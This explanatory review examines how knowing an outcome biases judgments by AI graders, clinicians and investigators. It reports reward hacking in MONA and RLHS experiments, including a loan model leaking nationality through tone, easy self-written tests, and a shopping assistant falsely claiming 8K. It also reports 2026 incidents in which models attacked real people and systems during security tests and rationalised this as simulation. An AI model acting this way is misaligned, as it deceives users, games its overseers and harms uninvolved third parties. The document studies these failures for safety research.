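Graders may also learn what someone else concluded, as the checkers in *Beyond the First Error* did. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested the effect of this knowledge on AI judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files to see whether an agent completed its task. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. Depending on the judge and the task, the note reversed up to 40 percent of correct verdicts.

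In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there, then failed the agent because the expert had failed it. In 67 to 75 percent of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models tested, the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert.

A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals from 18 to 5 percent for one of the Claude models. It also reduced helpful reversals, where the note corrected a mistaken judge, from 30 to 12 percent.

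Warnings had less effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, in which Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score short texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a low earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores with these prompts, by 0.03 to 0.71 points.

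The researchers tested a warning to disregard the earlier score, using one model and one summary. The model's score fell by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. The warning worked better when the same model sorted business messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label changed 10.2 percent of the model's correct decisions to that label without the warning and 4.3 percent with it.

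These results are not evidence about people. An AI judge may defer to a note because its training rewarded agreement with users, whereas a person may not trust the note at all.

### Approving actions by foresight

One way to keep labellers from seeing how things turned out is to have them judge each action before anyone knows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training agents this way. Their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

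In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose actions that increase its total reward, including rewards that come later. Write *r*₁ for the reward right after an action, *r*₂ and *r*₃ for the next two, and *γ* for a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. The two methods train the agent to maximize different sums:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …
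- MONA: *r*₁ + *a*

Here *a* is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's outcome. If the hospital's agent proposed to delete the old "tmp" folder, the overseer would score the proposal on the folder's name, its date and whatever else was known then, so a harmless outcome could not raise the score.

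Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three settings. In one, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. A second model penalized any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through its tone. For a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English and kept the same figures, it warned of "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without access to the nationality, and its decisions did not depend on nationality.

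In another setting, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but overly easy tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on tests it had not seen. In the third setting, a simple simulated agent learned to block a camera so it could score twice, and MONA prevented this too.

The loan experiment also tested a version of MONA in which approval depended on an outcome. A fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the quality of its decision became the approval score. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan *seems* good to the overseer, not on its consequences. In the safest form of approval they rank, the overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task personally.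 In the least safe, the overseer watches the real outcome, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

These experiments provide little evidence about human foresight, since AI models gave the approval in both language-model settings. In the loan task, the approval may hardly have mattered. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and got much the same results. The benefit probably came from no longer rewarding the agent's first step for making the second step go well.

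An overseer who relies on foresight can also reject good actions. Such an overseer would probably have rejected the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as flattering the user. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

### Collecting feedback in hindsight

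Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), argue for the opposite approach, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they give feedback. When people instead rate a chatbot right after a conversation, they have to predict how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Training on such ratings can therefore reward it for making people too optimistic.

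In the main experiments, a simulated customer asked a shopping assistant about three products, chose one or none, and rated the service. The researchers also scored how well the customer had actually done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8.

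With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' real score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, but neither did. With feedback after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and the real score both rose, and the assistant truthfully said that none of the products had 8K. Restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

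A language model played both the customer and the evaluator in these experiments. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study in which people did better with the RLHS assistant and were more satisfied with it. That supports using hindsight for advice, but it does not show how knowing the outcome affects people's ratings of reasoning.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that RLHS addresses flattery, a one-step problem, and that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step hacks. They would keep foresight feedback and find other ways to stop flattery. But they acknowledge that an agent under MONA can still gain by persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well, as the shopping assistant did with its customers.

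The safer method probably depends on what the system can influence. A shopping assistant that misleads a customer about a television's resolution cannot change the resolution itself, so the outcome is a useful check. An agent with access to the hospital's server could delete the log that would have revealed a loss. Feedback based on the recorded outcome would then reward the agent for hiding the loss.

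Hindsight feedback can also be unfair to a single decision and still favor the right behavior on average. In the earlier example, careful deletions destroyed something important 2 percent of the time and careless ones 10 percent. If an evaluator judged purely by outcome, giving 5 points after every harmless deletion and 1 after every loss, careful deletions would average 4.92 points and careless ones 4.60, so training would favor care.

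But this only works with enough cases. In a set of ten careless deletions, there is a 35 percent chance that none causes a loss, and the evaluator would then give all ten full marks.

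## Malpractice and clinical review, and what blinding does there

When a patient sues a doctor, each side usually hires other doctors to read the medical records and say whether the care was good enough. These experts nearly always know how the patient fared, just as the hospital's reviewers know about the lost records before they read the agent's trace. Medical researchers have tested the effect of this knowledge by giving professionals the same account of a decision with different outcomes, the kind of experiment that is missing for AI explanations. The participants all judged human clinicians, so applying the results to AI agents is an inference.

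### What the standard of care asks

The legal test is the *standard of care*. *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care* (Graber, Hartz and colleagues, 2005) explains that doctors must use the skill, knowledge and care that members of their profession ordinarily use in similar circumstances, but need not provide the best care known to medicine. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* (Hugh and Dekker, 2009) describes a similar rule in New South Wales, where doctors have a defense if their peers widely accepted conduct like theirs as competent at the time. Both rules depend on how the doctor acted in the circumstances of the time, not on how the patient fared.

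In a malpractice lawsuit, the patient must prove both that the care was poor and that it caused the injury. Nobody can judge causation without knowing what the injury was. An expert may therefore need the outcome to judge causation but have to ignore it when judging the care.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that a radiologist can examine an x-ray with reasonable care and still miss something the average radiologist would have found. The court asked how carefully the radiologist had looked, not whether a reasonable radiologist should have seen the abnormality. By the same reasoning, an AI agent could check a folder properly and still miss the relevant file.

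Experts who know about an injury find it hard to keep to this question. In one claim that Hugh and Dekker describe, the patient's expert assumed that a neurological problem must have been observable during the doctor's examination. The claims handler found nothing in the clinical records to support this. A later problem can be fair evidence of earlier signs, as Hedden's argument about missing evidence implies, but notes from the examination are usually better evidence.

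In another claim, a diabetic man had surgery for an ingrown toenail, developed an aggressive infection and lost his leg below the knee. An expert called the surgeon negligent for leaving out an antibiotic that kills anaerobic bacteria, and cited a handbook which stated that these bacteria are almost always involved in diabetic foot infections. Hugh and Dekker reply that this is true of the later stages, but that other bacteria usually start the infection, and the surgeon's antibiotics were appropriate for those. (One of them had given an expert opinion in the case, so they are not neutral.)

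They call this "micro-matching", comparing someone's actions with a situation that became clear only afterward. After the hospital's loss, a reviewer could similarly find a guideline on checking medical folders before deletion and fault the agent for breaking it. But the guideline would be relevant only if the agent had some sign that the folder was medical.

### The same care with a worse injury

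Brady notes that the results of malpractice suits often depend on how disabled the patient is, not on whether the doctor was negligent. But lawsuits over severe injuries may differ from others in many ways, so an experiment has to change the injury and keep everything else the same.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, started with 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong and caused either a temporary or a permanent injury. For each case they wrote a second version that was identical except for a plausible injury of the opposite severity. They then asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using only their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case,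 according to Cooper (1992) in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when Caplan and colleagues changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The similar size of the two changes makes it unlikely that the invented endings were simply less believable than the real ones. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

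Hugh and Dekker add that severe outcomes made the reviewers more willing to give a judgment. If fewer of them answered "impossible to judge", the share of "less than appropriate" ratings must have risen by more than the share of "appropriate" ratings fell.

Every patient in this study was injured, so the results concern the severity of harm, not whether harm occurred. This matters for AI incident reviews, which rarely include harmless cases. Reviewers might still rate the agent's reasoning lower if the records were permanently lost than if the hospital took a week to recover them.

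### Scoring a resident's diagnosis

*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) is the closest human parallel to rating a reasoning trace. The study involved 62 doctors in the Netherlands who supervise residents (qualified doctors in specialist training). Each supervisor read six invented cases in which a resident examined a patient, settled on a diagnosis and prescribed treatment. In every case, the symptoms fit two diagnoses, and the resident never considered or tested for the second.

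In one case, a patient was short of breath, and the resident assumed pneumonia and prescribed antibiotics without considering a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The two versions of the case differed only in the last paragraph, where the patient either recovered or got worse because of an undiagnosed embolism. Each supervisor read three cases with favorable outcomes and three with adverse outcomes, and did not know what the study was about.

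The supervisors scored the residents' performance from 1 to 10, where 6 is the lowest passing grade in the Netherlands. The same reasoning received an average score of 6.26, a pass, when the outcome was favorable and 5.25, a fail, when it was adverse.

The supervisors also wrote comments on what the resident had done well and badly, then scored the case again. Writing the comments changed neither the scores nor the size of the gap, perhaps because the supervisors still knew the outcome while they wrote.

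Adverse outcomes led to more criticism, averaging 2.35 negative points per case compared with 1.80 after favorable outcomes. The amount of praise hardly changed. About 97 percent of all the points concerned the diagnostic process, regardless of outcome, so someone who read only the comments would see few signs that the outcome had affected the score. Similarly, a reviewer might write "did not look inside the folder" after a loss and leave it out after a harmless deletion, and both reviews would appear to be about the reasoning.

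Van Sassen and colleagues also describe *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2016), an earlier experiment in which physicians looked for cognitive biases in written accounts of diagnoses. The physicians found twice as many errors when an ambiguous case ended in a wrong diagnosis as when the same process led to a correct one. Similarly, a false answer led the AI graders described earlier to find fault with a middle step in a sound solution.

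The residents' study shows that the supervisors' scores were inconsistent, but not which score was wrong. Not considering an embolism may deserve a failing grade, in which case the supervisors were too lenient when the patient recovered. The bad outcome could also have taught them something about how often such symptoms mean an embolism. But they had 19.5 years of experience on average, so one more patient should not have changed their estimate much.

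The parallel with a reasoning trace is also imperfect. The researchers wrote the cases, so the supervisors were not reading a resident's own explanation and had no reason to doubt that the account was complete.

### Does a bad outcome hurt, or a good one help?

Most of the outcome experiments described so far had no group that judged the decision without learning the outcome. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included one. The researchers asked 191 Dutch physicians, mostly emergency specialists, to rate the care in four cases chosen to range from excellent to poor care. For each case, they randomly assigned each physician to learn that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. The table shows the share of physicians who rated the care as adequate in three of the cases.

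| Case and intended quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, nearly all of the gap came from the bad outcome, which lowered the share of physicians who approved of the care by 40 percentage points. In the chest pain case, most of the gap came from the good outcome, which raised the share by 16 points. Few physicians approved of that care in the first place, so a bad outcome could not lower the share much further. The chest pain figures are less certain because each group contained only about 60 physicians.

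If the same pattern holds for AI agents, a bad outcome will lower ratings mostly when the reasoning was fairly careful, and a good outcome will raise them mostly when it was careless.

Some of the drop in the abdominal pain case could be justified. Suppose a single reviewer was 84 percent confident that the care was adequate before learning of the bad outcome, and 44 percent confident afterward. The odds of adequate care would have fallen from 5.25 to 0.79. By Bayes' rule, this reviewer must think that inadequate care makes the bad outcome almost seven times as likely as adequate care does. A change this large is hard to justify because the case described the care, though it would be plausible if the reviewer did not know what the doctor had done.

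### Two results with little or no effect

The fourth Dutch case, about a patient with a headache, showed no significant effect of outcome on ratings of care. Plaum and colleagues took their cases from an American study, *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (2011), and report that the headache case showed no significant effect there either.

The outcome had a very large effect in the abdominal pain case even though the care described was good, so the excellent care in the headache case may not explain why the outcome mattered less there. Plaum and colleagues point out that the bad outcome in the headache case was rare, and that physicians recognized this whether or not they knew it had happened. Their average estimates of its likelihood were 6.6 percent when they weren't told the outcome and 8.0 percent when they were told it was bad. In the abdominal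 pain case, the estimates rose from 14.9 to 32.4 percent. This fits the chain described earlier, in which knowing an outcome changes how likely it seems, which in turn changes judgments of the decision.

The effect of a bad outcome may also depend on whether reviewers can name something the doctor should have done differently. If the doctor did everything a careful colleague would have done, reviewers have little to criticize even when the outcome is bad. Nobes and colleagues found a similar result when Garmess was unarmed and only called out to the man upstairs.

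An earlier survey of Iowa physicians, led by Arthur Hartz, also found little effect from the patient's outcome. The seven cases, described in Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases*, were three closed lawsuits, three altered versions of two of these, and one active lawsuit. In each case a doctor had made the wrong diagnosis or failed to refer the patient to a specialist. Hartz's team asked the physicians whether the patient should have been referred. Changing the outcome barely affected their answers, while changing the symptoms affected them a lot.

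Hartz's question may explain part of the difference from the other studies. "Should this patient have been referred?" is about one action, and a physician can answer it by thinking about what to do with such a patient. When physicians rate the care overall, the outcome can more easily influence which facts seem important to them. The survey also quoted medical experts from both sides of each lawsuit, so every physician read arguments for and against the doctor, which resembles the "consider the opposite" remedy described earlier.

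But the question cannot be the whole explanation. Graber and colleagues, who included Hartz, report that in the same survey the outcome also had a much weaker effect on ratings of care than the doctor's decisions did. The outcome may still have had some effect, and with only three altered cases the survey could have missed a moderate one. None of these researchers varied the question, the quality of care and the supporting arguments separately, so it is not clear which matters most.

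This suggests that the hospital could ask reviewers whether the agent should have opened the folder before deleting it, instead of asking them to rate its reasoning out of ten. The narrower question may be less open to outcome bias, though nobody has tested this with AI agents.

### Hiding who is paying

Proposals for "blind" experts in malpractice cases can mean experts who don't know which side is paying them or experts who don't know what happened to the patient, and hiding one of these facts does not hide the other.

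Experts tend to favor the side that pays them, a problem that Hugh and Dekker call commissioning bias. To address it, Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, proposed that an intermediary choose a qualified expert, who would review the case without knowing which side asked for the opinion. Robertson argues that existing legal protections for lawyers' preparatory work make this a low-cost, risk-free strategy for either side. But if lawyers can drop opinions they dislike, the blind opinions that reach a court will mostly favor the side that presents them.

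In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. They randomly presented either one expert or neither as blind to which side had hired the expert. The trial was written to include negligent care, but only 46 percent of jurors found negligence when neither expert was blind.

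Jurors considered blind experts more credible. A blind expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the patient when testifying for the patient and halved them when testifying for the defense. If 46 percent of jurors initially favored a finding of negligence, doubling the odds would raise that share to about 63 percent, and halving them would lower it to about 30 percent. A blind expert also raised or lowered the damages by more than $100,000.

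These results show that blind experts are more persuasive, not that they are more accurate. A blind expert of this kind still knows that the patient was injured, and that knowledge can bias the expert's opinion. Jurors might then trust an opinion more because it is "blind", even though hindsight has affected it as much as any other opinion.

The same confusion could arise with AI incidents. If the hospital and the developer disagreed about the deletion, an intermediary could hire a reviewer without revealing which of them was paying. This would remove a reason to favor the client. But a reviewer who had read about the lost records would still know the outcome, so calling the review blind would be misleading without saying what the reviewer did not know.

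### Hiding the outcome

Radiology is well suited to hiding the outcome, because another radiologist can read the original scan without knowing what happened to the patient. Durand, Robertson and colleagues (2014), in *Expert witness blinding strategies to mitigate bias in radiology malpractice cases*, reviewed proposals for doing this. They distinguish biases in the expert's thinking, including hindsight and outcome bias, from biases that come from how the legal system selects and pays experts. They conclude that suitable blinding can greatly reduce or eliminate many biases of both kinds.

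In *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) tested blinded review using a real lawsuit. According to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*, the researchers sent six CT scans to 31 radiologists and asked them to read the scans as they would in an emergency room. One scan came from a lawsuit over a spinal injury, but the radiologists did not know which. Another scan had three obvious problems, which all of the radiologists identified.

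Four paid experts in the lawsuit had reported a fractured vertebra and a joint that was one millimeter too wide, but none of the 31 radiologists reported either finding. If the 31 were a random sample, probably no more than about one radiologist in ten would report them under these conditions. That is strong evidence that missing them was consistent with ordinary practice.

It is weaker evidence that knowing the outcome misled the experts. Lawyers had chosen and paid them, and later scans had shown that the patient's vertebrae were injured. The experts may have been right about the joint. Blind readings show what radiologists would ordinarily report, which is what matters for the standard of care, but not whether the injury was visible to someone who knew where to look.

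Blinding did not favor the sued radiologist on every point. The experts had also reported a less important fracture that the radiologist had missed, and 19 of the 31 blind readers saw it.

Brady cites a more direct comparison, a 1993 study in which Harvey and colleagues looked at earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41 percent of cases when they read the images blind, and in 75 percent when they knew about the later findings. Some of the extra signs were probably real but hard to notice, while others may have been normal tissue that looked suspicious in hindsight. Either way, the 75 percent figure overstates what a radiologist would have found at the time.

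Blind reviewers can also be harsh. Graber and colleagues summarized the records of a 35-year-old woman who went to a hospital with severe abdominal pain and died of a perforated ulcer. Their summary ended a few hours before her death and left out the outcome. They sent it to 20 randomly chosen community physicians, 18 of whom replied, and to 16 academic physicians, all of whom replied.

All of the academic physicians and 89 percent of the community physicians judged the care to be below standard. All of the community physicians would have ordered a CT scan or called a surgeon, and the doctor in the case had done neither on admission. At the first hearing, the defense asked to negotiate a settlement, and the patient's lawyer attributed this partly to the survey.

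### What reviewers can still guess

The most common objection to this kind of blinding is that outcomes are hard to hide. Hugh and Dekker quote a radiologist whose only question on receiving x-rays from a lawyer is "what was missed on these films?" Hiding the injury does not help much if the request reveals that something went wrong. Hugh and Dekker think the only way to recreate the original conditions exactly is to slip the x-rays unannounced into a stack of routine ones. Others have proposed the same for the slides that pathologists examine for cancer. Hugh and Dekker call this "utopian" and say it almost never happens in Australian legal practice.

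Semelka and colleagues showed that a form of blinding is possible by mixing the disputed scan with five others. But each radiologist had to read six scans to give one opinion on the disputed one. Graber and colleagues did not mix their case with others. They told the physicians that the case was real and that they were testing a way to improve the malpractice system. The physicians could easily have guessed that the patient had been harmed, which may have made their ratings harsher.

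Mixing the disputed case with others should be easier with AI agents, because developers often have logs of many similar actions. The hospital could give reviewers the trace of the disputed deletion along with traces of 19 other deletions of old "tmp" folders, all cut off before the outcome. The other traces would have to look similar, because if the disputed one were the only trace from a medical server, the reviewers would soon guess which deletion caused the trouble.

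Knowing the outcome can also bias the choice of which cases to review. Plaum and colleagues point out that reviews concentrate on bad outcomes, so poor care goes unnoticed when the patient does well. *Investigators are human too* reports that patient-safety investigators considered it more important to investigate an incident when the patient had died. Blinding the reviewers does not correct this selection. A hospital that blindly reviewed only the deletions that had caused losses would still learn nothing about careless deletions that had not.

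Outcome knowledge can also enter through the person who prepares the file. In the abdominal pain study, two physicians independently summarized the records, and their summary was meant to include the decisions most likely to have affected the outcome. Those decisions are much easier to pick out after an autopsy. The physicians who answered the survey did not see the outcome, but they read a summary whose writers may have known it.

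Graber and colleagues had two more physicians check the summary for unclear or missing information. This helps, but hindsight can still bias the summary if the checkers also know the outcome. Hindsight could bias the review of a long agent session in the same way if someone who knows about the loss chooses which 50 lines of the log the reviewers read. A fixed rule, such as including everything the agent read and wrote in the hour before the deletion, would reduce this bias.

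Van Sassen and colleagues object to blinding in daily practice for a different reason. They consider it neither feasible nor desirable to withhold the outcome until the supervisor has given feedback, because supervisors who know about a mistake give more specific advice. Their data only partly support this. Negative comments were twice as likely as positive ones to be specific, and adverse outcomes led to more negative comments, but the outcome itself had no significant effect on how specific they were. The resident had also made the same mistake in both versions, so residents whose patients recovered needed the advice just as much.

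They recommend separating the numerical score from the written feedback. For example, the supervisor could record the score, then learn the outcome and write the comments. This works only if the supervisor does not already know what happened to the patient.

For misdiagnosis cases in which the outcome cannot be hidden, Hugh and Dekker suggest a version of "consider the opposite" where experts give reasons why each of the other possible diagnoses might have been correct. They report that this approach may work less well with judges than with jurors.

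### Reviewers who disagree anyway

Blinding would matter less if reviewers agreed little even when they all knew the same outcome. In a talk that Cooper summarizes, Frederick Cheney, one of the researchers behind the severity experiment, described a study in which pairs of reviewers independently examined the same malpractice claims. Their agreement on whether care was appropriate was fair to good overall, but Cheney thought experts agreed so little about the standard of care that US courts' reliance on individual expert witnesses was a weakness. Doctors also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In a study that Brady cites, three experienced radiologists reread 60 scans without seeing the original reports, and had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26 percent of cases and with their own in 32 percent.

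In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps and agreed on the appropriateness of care more often than chance would predict (*P* < 0.0001). The *P* value does not measure how closely they agreed.

Outcome bias can produce high agreement. In the study that Cheney described, pairs of reviewers agreed only slightly about claims with temporary injuries, but their agreement about permanent injuries was fair to good. This may be because reviewers tend to judge care as inappropriate whenever the injury is permanent. Labellers might likewise agree about an AI's reasoning because they all know its answer is wrong, so their agreement would not show that their labels were accurate.

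Adding reviewers reduces the error from random disagreement, so such disagreement doesn't justify telling them the outcome. If half of all physicians would approve of some treatment, the share in a random sample of 16 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 16) = 0.125. The result will usually fall within 25 percentage points of the true share, or within about 12 points with 64 physicians. But if knowing about the injury lowers the approval rate by 30 points, samples of either size will be wrong by about 30 points on average.

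## Investigating accidents and AI incidents

Accident investigators nearly always know the outcome, so they try to limit hindsight bias through the questions they ask. These questions come from fields such as aviation and medicine, where investigators can usually interview the people involved. In 2026, after AI agents attacked real targets during several security tests, investigators had to ask similar questions about reasoning traces.

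### Four practices against hindsight

Investigators often begin with a timeline of what each person knew at each moment, leaving out anything that emerged later. The hospital's timeline might show the agent listing the folders at 2:14, writing at 2:15 that one looked temporary, and deleting it at 2:16. The patient records would not enter the timeline until 9:00 the next morning, when a nurse could not find them.

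A timeline can show what someone knew, but it helps less in judging what they *should* have concluded. In Kneer and Machery's bath story, the outcome affected this second kind of judgment.

Investigators then ask why the action made sense at the time. Sidney Dekker bases this question on *local rationality*, the idea that people do what seems reasonable given their goals, knowledge and focus. "The agent failed to look inside the folder" describes something that didn't happen. An investigator who follows Dekker would ask why opening the folder seemed unnecessary. Perhaps the disk was nearly full, and the last 40 folders with similar names had all held junk.

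This resembles the "consider the opposite" remedy, because the investigator has to argue against the obvious verdict. It probably helps only if investigators look for specific reasons the verdict could be wrong, since telling people to ignore an outcome does little. It could also backfire if a neat account of the deletion makes the loss seem inevitable.

In the *substitution test*, which the psychologist James Reason popularized, investigators ask whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, the problem likely lies in the situation, and replacing the person won't prevent a similar accident.

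Investigators often imagine the answer to the test, which makes it less reliable. Caplan's anesthesiologists did something similar, and the severity of the injury still affected their answers. A survey of real peers who do not know the outcome, like the radiologists who read the disputed scan, is more trustworthy.

In a *blameless review*, the organization promises not to punish honest mistakes, so that people have less reason to hide what they did. Software companies often hold such reviews after outages. The promise might also reduce outcome bias, because in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments the outcome affected judgments about punishment the most. But reviewers can still overestimate how foreseeable the loss was.

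All of this evidence is indirect. Controlled tests of the four practices seem scarce, and *Investigators are human too* (2025) still lists investigator training, blinding and independent verification among the remedies that researchers need to test.

### When investigators know how the patient fared

The same paper reports an online experiment with 212 people (100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety). They read about three hospital incidents, each followed by the findings of an investigation. The researchers varied only the patient's outcome, which was little or no harm, severe harm or death. Each participant saw all three outcomes, each in a different incident, so nobody could compare two versions of the same incident.

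Participants rated each incident on five-point scales, then chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive. The table shows the average ratings and the share of each group that chose a punitive recommendation.

| Judgment | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable the incident was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
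| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Punitive choice, public | 25.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% |
| Punitive choice, healthcare staff | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Punitive choice, experts | 14.6% | 12.2% | 24.4% |

The outcome affected participants' judgments of responsibility even though they had already read what an investigation found had contributed to each incident. The effect was small, at 0.26 points between incidents with no or low harm and those that ended in death (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.41).

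The researchers also scored each person's recommendations from −1 (all punitive) to 3 (all strong changes to the system). The average score was 2.04 after little or no harm and 1.96 after a death, which was not a significant difference. So the patient's death made more people willing to punish staff but had little effect on the rest of their advice.

The researchers conclude that expertise in patient safety reduces the bias. Experts were more lenient overall and held staff less responsible than the public did, but the figures on punitive recommendations don't show that the outcome affected them less. The share of experts who chose a punitive recommendation rose by about 10 percentage points between the mildest and worst outcomes, compared with 9 points for the public and 13 for healthcare staff. With only 41 experts, that rise amounts to four people.

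Ratings of avoidability did not depend on the outcome, but this does not rule out hindsight bias. Participants always knew that something had gone wrong, even when the patient was fine, so hindsight could have raised all the ratings equally. The researchers suggest this as a reason why the ratings were so high.

In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave focus groups of doctors a psychiatric case based on a real homicide investigation. The doctors first discussed the patient's risk without knowing the outcome. Halfway through, the facilitators told them that the case had ended in a suicide, in a homicide or without any incident, and some doctors changed their view of the case.

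In the preliminary results (n = 10), the doctors kept the treatment plans they had favored, but once they knew the outcome they judged the case differently and built stories to explain it. Doctors who learned of a homicide pointed to passages about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those who learned that nothing had happened saw the patient's original treatment plan far more favorably.

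The rereading after the homicide suggests that an investigator who knows the ending may build a timeline from the warning signs that fit it and leave out others that seemed equally important at the time. But the study was small, and Hadjioannou and colleagues do not mention a group that continued its discussion without learning an ending, so further discussion alone may explain some of the changes.

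### The Mythos 5 investigations

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, discovered an incident in its own testing. It had given several models an exercise to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and that the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test.

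According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted, so the knowledge most likely to bias reviewers was that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas" and stated that they were simulated, but a reviewer who knows otherwise may think every sign of a real person was obvious.

In August, the institute's researchers were not yet sure how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). For the October report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* how consistently the model made such statements and how they related to its decision to attack. They also asked whether the statements were reasonable given the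 information the model had, which is close to Dekker's question.

They concluded that the statements were unreasonable and that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting conclusions because they allowed it to continue the task. They listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid. In 90 percent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation. Many human programmers keep such files, so this one wasn't evidence either way. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

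Another invalid reason for thinking the world was simulated, given in 12 percent of answers, was that the date was 2026. The mistake is understandable, since that date may be unexpected for a model trained on older text. But people always use a model after its training data ends, so an unexpected date is poor evidence of a simulation.

Anthropic had initially been more willing to accept such claims. On July 30, it disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error gave it to them. Because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their traces, Anthropic concluded that they believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

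By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning as an issue in both its own incidents and the institute's. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of its own incidents, in which it withdrew the earlier interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' statements.

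One of the experiments behind this change works like a substitution test. Anthropic took an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems and showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received, separately and without the rest of the trace. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as evidence of a real system. In the original trace, the model had clearly labelled about 1 percent as real, described 72 percent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27 percent.

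The copies were unusually well-matched peers of the original model and did not know how the incident ended. The comparison still exaggerates the bias somewhat. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, whereas the original model commented only when it chose to. The original model also had good reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions ruled out internet access. Such an expectation can outweigh a few signs to the contrary, but it becomes hard to defend after hundreds.

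### Protection against the reviewers' own hindsight

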